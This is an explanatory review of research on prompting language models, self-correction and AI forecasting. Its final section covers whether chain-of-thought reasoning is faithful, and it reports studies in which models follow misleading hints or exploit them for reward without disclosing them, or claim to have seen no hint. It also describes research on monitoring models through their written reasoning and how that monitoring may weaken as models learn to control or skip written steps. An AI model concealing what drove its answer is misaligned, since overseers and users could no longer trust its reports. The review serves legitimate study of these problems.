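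Critics objected that such experiments covered only a few easy tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen for their difficulty. Examples with invalid logic did nearly as well on average as valid ones, and better than examples with answers alone. The study tested only one model, OpenAI's Codex. While preparing it, the researchers found errors in three of the supposedly valid prompts from an earlier study. One gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123 instead of 183, although 123 happened to be the right answer to the original problem.

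These results show that a model can benefit from examples without learning a procedure from them, but not that it is unable to learn one. The invalid solutions in both reasoning studies still ended in correct answers, and a model that can already add and subtract has little need to learn how from the prompt. A better test would use a task that the model fails without help.

### Can examples teach a procedure?

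*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used such a task, Blocksworld, in which a model must plan how to rearrange blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others one by one. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems without examples and 5.0% when told to think step by step. It solved 59.3% when given worked examples of exactly this kind of stacking.

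Stechly and colleagues conclude that examples help only when they are very specific to the problem, but their own figures are somewhat more favourable to general examples. They also wrote examples of a general method that solves any Blocksworld problem by taking all the stacks apart and rebuilding them. With these, GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the simple problems, and Claude 3 Opus solved 37.1%, compared with 24.5% when its examples were specific. With an even more general prompt, which explained what makes any plan valid, GPT-4 solved 6.9%.

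The results on taller stacks are stronger evidence that the models had not learned the procedure. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20. A person who can stack three blocks in order can stack 20, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew.

GPT-4-Turbo showed a similar pattern when simplifying long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. It solved all 118 possible one-step problems but failed on long expressions, even with worked examples. Mistakes in basic arithmetic can't explain these failures, but the model may have lost its place among the brackets. It did much better at tracking a coin through a series of flips. With the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had used for this task, it made no mistakes on series of up to four steps, and its accuracy stayed above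 90% until the series reached about 31 steps.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones can handle much longer problems. But models can still fail to apply a rule stated in the prompt. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a problem is rewritten in a logically equivalent form, such as changing "if it rained, the grass is wet" to "if the grass is not wet, it did not rain". The models often changed their answers. Giving them the rules of equivalence, with explanations and formulas, brought little or no improvement.

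Examples can be much more effective when the model has to learn a simple frequency. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) asked small open models to predict a coin flip. Every model started with a bias towards heads. Telling them that the coin landed on heads, say, 20% of the time had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing the models a series of flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved their predictions, although even 100 did not eliminate the error.

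The predictions also changed in roughly the way that Bayes' rule requires. A standard way to estimate a coin's bias is to keep two running totals, $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, whose starting values represent the initial belief. With $h = 1$ for heads and $h = 0$ for tails, each flip changes the totals and the estimated probability of heads, $\hat{p}$, as follows:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + h, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (1-h), \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

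If $\gamma = 1$, this is Bayes' rule for a coin whose bias never changes. Starting from $\alpha = \beta = 1$, three heads and one tail give a predicted chance of heads of 4/6, or 67%. If $\gamma$ is below 1, older flips count less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a flip made ten flips before the latest one counts about a third as much. Gupta and colleagues showed the models 100 flips of a coin that switched halfway from 75% heads to 25%. The version with $\gamma$ slightly below 1 matched the models' predictions well, in some cases almost perfectly.

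Gupta and colleagues claim only that the predictions behave like Bayesian ones. They chose $\gamma$ to fit each model after the fact, which makes a good match easier to get. Predicting the next word from how often it has appeared so far is also very close to what language models learn in their original training, so success here may not carry over to other kinds of evidence. The medical-test problem, for instance, states its 1% base rate in words, and these models mostly ignored a rate given that way.

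### Examples can get in the way

Worked examples can lower the accuracy of a model that already reasons well. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, got 83.8% right when the prompt contained only the problem, but at most 74.2% with human-written examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, improved from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with examples, but the instruction "Let's think step by step" worked slightly better, at 81.4%.

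Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. When they used Mathstral's own correct solutions as examples, its accuracy recovered to 83.6%, about the same as with no examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also reports that the usual worked examples were largely ineffective for the open models of its time.

Some apparent failures come from the scoring. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0% under a rule that looked for the final number after a particular marker, because the model had not copied that format. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its final number, it scored 86.9%.

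Examples that show only the final answer can also suppress useful reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before each GSM8K question, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell 5.7 points compared with simply requesting the final answer. When they forced short answers in both conditions, so that there was no reasoning to suppress, the same examples raised accuracy 2.9 points. With a recent model, it is therefore worth testing the prompt without examples first.

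### Asking a model to check its own answer

Asking a model to review and revise its answer can lower accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Asking the models to look for problems seems to have led them to change correct answers.

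Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A correct first answer was never revised, so revision could not lower the score. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this rule but fell to 74.7% without it. The rule isn't usable in practice, because a user who already had the correct answers would have no reason to ask the model.

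Huang and colleagues also point out that reviewing an answer takes extra computation, which a user could apply in other ways. They compared a debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 with taking the most common of several independent answers. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K and the vote reached 88.2%.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues inserted errors into models' reasoning and let the models continue. Many open models, including some not specially trained in long reasoning, corrected the errors. So a model can sometimes repair a mistake while it is still working on a problem, even if asking it afterward to review its answer does not help.

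Whether such a request helps seems to depend on how easy the answer is to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. A second attempt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from correct to wrong.

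On multiple-choice reasoning problems, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so the review did not improve accuracy. A Gemini Pro model corrected 10.6% of its answers to very difficult expert questions and changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare these second attempts with a vote among independent answers, so voting might produce some of the same gains without any self-criticism.

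In the dropout problem, a model asked to check its work can test whether its probabilities for leaving and staying add up to 100% and whether its recommendation follows from the stated losses. It has no comparable test for whether the 15% estimate is right, and asking it to reconsider that number may just produce a different one.

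## Do prompts or training make a model a better forecaster?

We can't check whether 15% is the right dropout risk for one student, but if a model gives that estimate for a thousand students, we can check whether about 150 of them eventually leave. Researchers test forecasting in the same way, by comparing a model's probabilities with what happened. They use events from after the model's training data ends, so it can't have memorized the outcomes. In these tests, rewording the prompt has made little difference, and some sophisticated prompts have made forecasts worse. Training on past outcomes has helped much more, although a simple correction for overconfidence might achieve part of the same gain.

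### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. For $N$ forecasts, let $p_i$ be the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

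Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). A forecast of 90% scores 0.25, which is no better than answering 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

A low Brier score does not always show forecasting skill. If only 20% of the events in a test happen, someone who answers 20% to every question scores 0.16. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a constant forecast. Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because the score of a constant forecast depends on how often the events happen. The most useful evidence comes from testing two methods on the same questions.

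### Thirty-eight prompts on the same hundred questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, made that comparison for a wide range of prompts. The team included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists known for their research on *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The team gave 100 yes-or-no questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all now old models. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, and covered subjects such as conflicts, elections, interest rates and the weather. They all resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

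The control prompt contained only a request for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format. The other 37 prompts each added or changed one idea. The models received no news articles, so they relied on what they had learned in training. The table shows the control and eight other prompts. A negative change means the forecasts improved.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50%, in points |
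|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 |
| Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would this happen? | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| You are a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | 17.1 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Three example forecasts | +0.007 | 15.4 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
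| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, only the last two prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The effect was large for these models because their average scores over all prompts ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and worsening by 0.03 would remove most of their advantage over answering 50% every time.

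The Bayesian prompt instructed the model to start with a prior probability, update it for each new piece of information, and finish with a posterior probability. This method is sound in principle, and it is close to the prompt about historical frequency, which instructed the model to start from a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. But the Bayesian prompt called for a separate update for each detail. Without any news to read, a model could only update on details from its training. If several of those details reflect the same underlying fact, counting each one separately pushes the forecast too far. Schoenegger and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it.

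The Bayesian prompt also produced the most extreme forecasts, which have to be right more often to improve the score. Moving a forecast from 63% to 70% improves the score by 0.047 if the event happens but worsens it by 0.093 if it does not, so the move helps only if such events happen at least two-thirds of the time. But extreme forecasts can't be the prompt's only problem, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts away from 50% and scored slightly better than the control.

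A simpler analysis did find small but significant gains from the two prompts about frequencies (0.019 and 0.016) and from one that asked for a general principle before the forecast (0.015). But it treated every forecast as independent evidence. Four models answering the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so this analysis overstates the amount of evidence.

The study can rule out large gains better than small ones. In the main analysis, the margin of error for each prompt was about ±0.011, so asking about frequencies might really help. A gain of 0.014 would be worth having. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated in October 2025 that language models' scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year.

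### Longer prompts, including one from superforecasters

Adding a single idea to a prompt might be too little to help, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts. Some combined the most promising ideas from the first study, and others came from earlier research or from tools that write prompts automatically. The researchers used the same 100 questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

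None of the longer prompts improved forecasts significantly. The best one combined base rates, pros and cons, and imagined scenarios, and improved the Brier score by only 0.009. It should have had an advantage, because the researchers chose its components for doing well on these same questions.

One prompt, written by superforecasters, made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023. It told the model to state the odds of the event and think of two or three related statements that would make it more or less likely. The model then gave new odds assuming each statement was true, and combined everything into one forecast. A procedure that suits an experienced forecaster can evidently fail when a model follows it, perhaps because the model has to guess another probability at each step.

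### Letting a program search for the prompt

People might be bad at guessing which prompts work. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote a program that generates prompts, tests them on past questions and keeps the best. He then tried the top two prompts for each model on 230 new questions. His control prompt was already fairly detailed, supplying research on the question and asking the model to consider the time left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about.

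Wilson scored the models against the Metaculus community's forecasts, which he treated as the true probabilities. On his scale, always answering 50% earned 0 points and matching the community earned 38.8. The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, rose from −6.4 points with the control prompt to 11.7 with the better of the two new prompts. GPT-4.1 rose from 15.0 to 21.5, but the error bars overlapped. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 20.3 with the control prompt and at most 18.1 with the new ones.

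A prompt that helped one model did not necessarily help another. The prompts that the program found for GPT-4.1 also raised the scores of two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but lowered those of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The gain for GPT-4.1 then disappeared in a live tournament in autumn 2025. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's review of its own research, reports that the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the original prompt averaged 4.71. One possible reason is that the program had rewarded agreement with the community, whose forecasts can be out of date or wrong. The review also reports that prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than others in both rounds of optimization, although the samples were small.

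In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models analyse their past forecasts and revise their own prompting strategies, but the revisions did not make them better forecasters either.

Prompting has had at least one striking success. Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that a hobbyist's bot using only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini finished 8th in a tournament in early 2025, while Metaculus's own simple GPT-4o bot finished 44th. This example was picked afterwards from a large field, so luck may have played a part. The same report concludes that the model matters more than the prompt, and the best bot in that tournament used a single prompt with o1.

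### Training on what happened

Every resolved question can serve as a training example, because the forecast can be scored against the outcome. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues had a model write several chains of reasoning about past questions, each ending in a forecast. They then used the outcomes to select forecasts that beat the crowd's, and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning behind those forecasts.

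Selecting examples this way can reward overconfidence unless developers guard against it. If an event has a 70% chance and the crowd forecasts 70%, a forecast of 95% will beat the crowd whenever the event happens, so the overconfident reasoning will end up in the training data 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule avoids this by also penalizing the model heavily the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen.

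In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on yes-or-no questions. About 10,000 came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 100,000 more were machine-generated. For each question, the model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

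Their first attempts show how easily this training can go wrong. A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It also rescales the scores so that they have the same spread for every question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model gives one forecast of 90% and another of 95%. The 95% forecast scores better by 0.0075 if the event happens and worse by 0.0925 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, the 90% forecast has the better average score because it is ahead less often but by much more. Rescaling makes the gap the same size every time, so the 95% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten, gets the better average and the model learns to exaggerate.

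With this version of the algorithm, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one answer, the model wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." Without the rescaling, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. The researchers added penalties for nonsense, foreign-language text and missing explanations, which reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

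The best version, which used a different algorithm, lowered the Brier score on 3,300 new questions from 0.214 to 0.195. Averaging seven of its forecasts lowered the score to 0.193, about level with OpenAI's much larger o1 at 0.197. The same method scored 0.197 when trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions, so ten times as much training data made little difference.

Polymarket's prices scored 0.162, so the betting market was still considerably more accurate than the trained model. But the trained model was as well calibrated as the market. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 12 percentage points before training to about 4 after. The market's advantage must therefore have been in telling likely events from unlikely ones.

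*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, produced larger gains. The team trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that other models had generated from news articles. They tested it on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Model | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
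|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-32B after training, one forecast | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, one forecast | 0.211 | 0.226 |

The trained model also beat a prompted model with about seven times as many weights, and asking the original model seven times improved its forecasts little. But the original model, Qwen3-32B, was barely better than someone who answers 50% to every question.

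### How much of the gain is better calibration?

A developer can reduce overconfidence without changing the model. One method, *Platt scaling*, fits a simple formula to past forecasts and uses it to adjust new ones, for example by pulling them closer to 50%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved the Brier scores of tournament bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

A rough calculation suggests that recalibration could have achieved much of the improvement in the table. On the Metaculus questions, untrained Qwen3-32B had an average gap of 0.2175 between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Shifting a group of forecasts to remove a gap of size $g$ lowers their Brier score by $g^2$. Removing all the gaps would therefore lower the score by at least $0.2175^2$, or 0.047, to about 0.200. Training lowered it by 0.068, to 0.179.

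This estimate overstates the benefit of recalibration because it uses the answers to the test questions, which a developer would not have in advance. Still, it shows that prompting alone is too weak a baseline for judging what training adds. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing training with an external correction, using the same model, data and amount of computing for both.

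Open-ended questions provide better evidence that training can do more than adjust confidence, because changing a model's confidence in a wrong answer doesn't give it the right one. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight model on about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model had to name an answer and state its confidence. After training, it named the right answer more often, was better calibrated, and was competitive with much larger commercial models.

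The choice of reward mattered here too. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse, since the model lost nothing by being overconfident. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score made the model explore less on hard questions. Under that rule, any answer with a confidence of zero earns zero points, so a model that is usually wrong can avoid losing points by reporting zero confidence instead of looking for a better answer. Chandak and colleagues got the best results by combining the two rewards. They also had to remove hints about the answers from the questions, because training with the hints left in made the model worse at forecasting.

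### Information can matter more than either

Prompts can supply evidence as well as tell a model how to reason. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* separates the effects of evidence and training. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions, with the Brier score as the reward. Before each forecast, other AI systems researched the question and put a summary in the prompt. The model also had a tool for combining several scenarios into one probability.

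Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus's scale, where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight. It then scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading models in the comparison, which had outscored it before training. Answering 18.8% to every question, the share that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

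Training added 7 points when the model had the research and the tool, but only 3 when it had neither. The model trained without them never reached the score that the untrained model got with them.

Training does not always produce a better forecaster. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* describes a version of o4-mini that was trained with OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service and entered in a small Metaculus tournament. The fine-tuned model averaged −0.7 points on yes-or-no questions, compared with 2.4 for a simpler baseline. It scored higher than the baseline on numerical questions, 14.6 to 9.3, but lower overall. The sample was small, and the fine-tuned bot also used a more complicated multi-agent setup, so the training may not have caused the difference.

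Many favourable results come from tests on past questions, where the news articles or search results that a model reads can reveal the outcome. Live tests avoid this problem. Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model that reached first place on a live sports forecasting leaderboard, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, but sport is a narrow subject. The same review finds that fine-tuning has brought open models close to the leading commercial ones, but not ahead of the best of them.

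### Where current models stand

On ForecastBench, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, Cassi AI's, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgment about one-off events.

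Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. Some competitors combine models they have trained themselves with commercial ones. The leaderboard therefore shows how good AI forecasting has become, but not how much of the improvement came from prompts and how much from training.

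Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment to put the two groups on the same scale. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Another criticism is that a system could do well on the market questions by copying the current market price, which ForecastBench gives to each forecaster. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the site, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price by August 2026.

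Metaculus compares its professional forecasters with AI systems on new questions, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

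Most of the leading systems are specialized, with their own software for research and for combining forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus also ran many models with the same prompt, and the best of these, GPT-5.1, finished 18th among all the bots (*FutureEval Spring Results*). In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems.

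## When does prompted reasoning look better without being more accurate?

Most people who use a language model have to judge its answer from the text alone, whereas forecasters can wait for the outcome, and the text can mislead. Telling models to act as rational investors raised their stated confidence more than their share of rational choices, and telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts bolder and worse.

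Written reasoning can look better than it is because the steps did not produce the answer, readers trust long and confident explanations, or the models researchers use as graders give higher scores for style.

### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test it by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and looking at the cases where the model switches to that answer. If the reasoning never mentions the hint, it has probably left out the reason for the switch.

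Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They prompted models to reason step by step on tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Some prompts contained worked examples in which the positions of the answers followed a pattern, and others included a statement that an authority favoured a certain answer. These cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention the cues.

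In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hints. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so greater length did not indicate a fuller account. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that used hints in a question while writing that they saw none.

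Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. On average, the hints changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model.

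Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of more than 10,000 such cases. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have been more lenient. The scoring rule also matters. For the professor hint, the overall acknowledgment rate was 97.3% when almost any mention of the professor counted, but 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

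A model can also change its answer by chance rather than because of the hint, in which case its reasoning can omit the hint and still be complete. Young removed most of the randomness from the models' output but asked each question only once without a hint, so the data may include such cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the broader objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

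A user who reads only the final answer is likely to miss a hint's influence. In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that in 11.8% of the cases where a model followed a hint, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

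Training seems to help in some ways and hurt in others. Young cites work by Feng and colleagues that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although that work tested only one kind of hint. But rewarding a model for its final answer doesn't reward it for writing down how it got there. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

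### When a model needs its written steps

Even without a misleading hint, a model can settle on an answer long before its reasoning ends. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights working out which of five runners has the greatest average speed. After one step, the model already gave its final answer a probability of 97%. It then wrote ten more steps that calculated the speeds correctly, but none changed that probability by more than 3 percentage points.

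Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether this depends on question difficulty. They ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, where graduate-level science questions usually take several steps to answer.

The researchers stopped the models at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the final answer from the numbers inside the model as it runs. They also gave the unfinished reasoning to another model and asked whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

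On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often revealed the final choice well before the text did. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the models were working out the answer as they wrote. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved during the reasoning, with 0 meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

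Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) shortened reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. Much of the text in a long answer may therefore add nothing to its accuracy.

Some visible signs of thinking seem to be real. In Boppana and colleagues' tests, backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the model's leaning. But a model prompted to write "wait, let me reconsider" could produce the words without the change, so this result may not hold for reasoning that imitates a requested style.

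Steps that a model needs can still be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often came with invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. *Drop the Act* (2026) therefore treats as separate questions whether the model could already give the answer before it finished writing, whether the steps logically support the answer, and whether they caused it. The runner calculation logically supports its answer, even though the model had apparently reached that answer before doing the calculation.

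Likewise, in the dropout problem, a model might recognize at once that supporting the student is the better option and only then write out the expected losses. The calculation is still useful because a reader can check it.

Incomplete reasoning can also help detect bad behaviour, because a monitor needs only some sign of the problem, not a full account of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and final outputs.

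But written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning. Some changes to the models' internal design also improved this ability. A more capable model can therefore do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A December 2026 post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same relationship.

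OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. It calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

Developers may be able to counteract this trend. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an additional training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. This made the reasoning more consistent with the output in every setting they tried, including when earlier training had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. However, the output can still be wrong when the reasoning is consistent with it.

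If a prompt makes a model's reasoning more faithful, changing the reasoning steps should affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by cutting their reasoning short or adding mistakes, and Young reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. A model might also keep its answer because it noticed and corrected the mistake, as many models did in Silver and colleagues' study, so researchers have to read what the model writes after the mistake. To find out whether a prompt makes answers more accurate, researchers still have to check more answers.

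### Longer explanations make readers more confident

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In their first experiment, 122 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. These models are old, but the experiment mainly tests the readers.

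The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. One comparison used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers between 0.59 and 0.60. Most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were right did not reach the people reading the explanations.

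Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. The size of this error may not apply to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, with a median of about 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were correct. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the third version.

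How confident the wording sounded also had a strong effect on readers, and developers can use this to help them. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Readers' estimates of how likely an answer was to be right became better calibrated, and readers could better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because readers can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

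Prompting a model to sound unsure is useful only when the instruction is based on a measurement of the model's confidence. Telling a model to sound like an expert changes the tone of its right and wrong answers alike.

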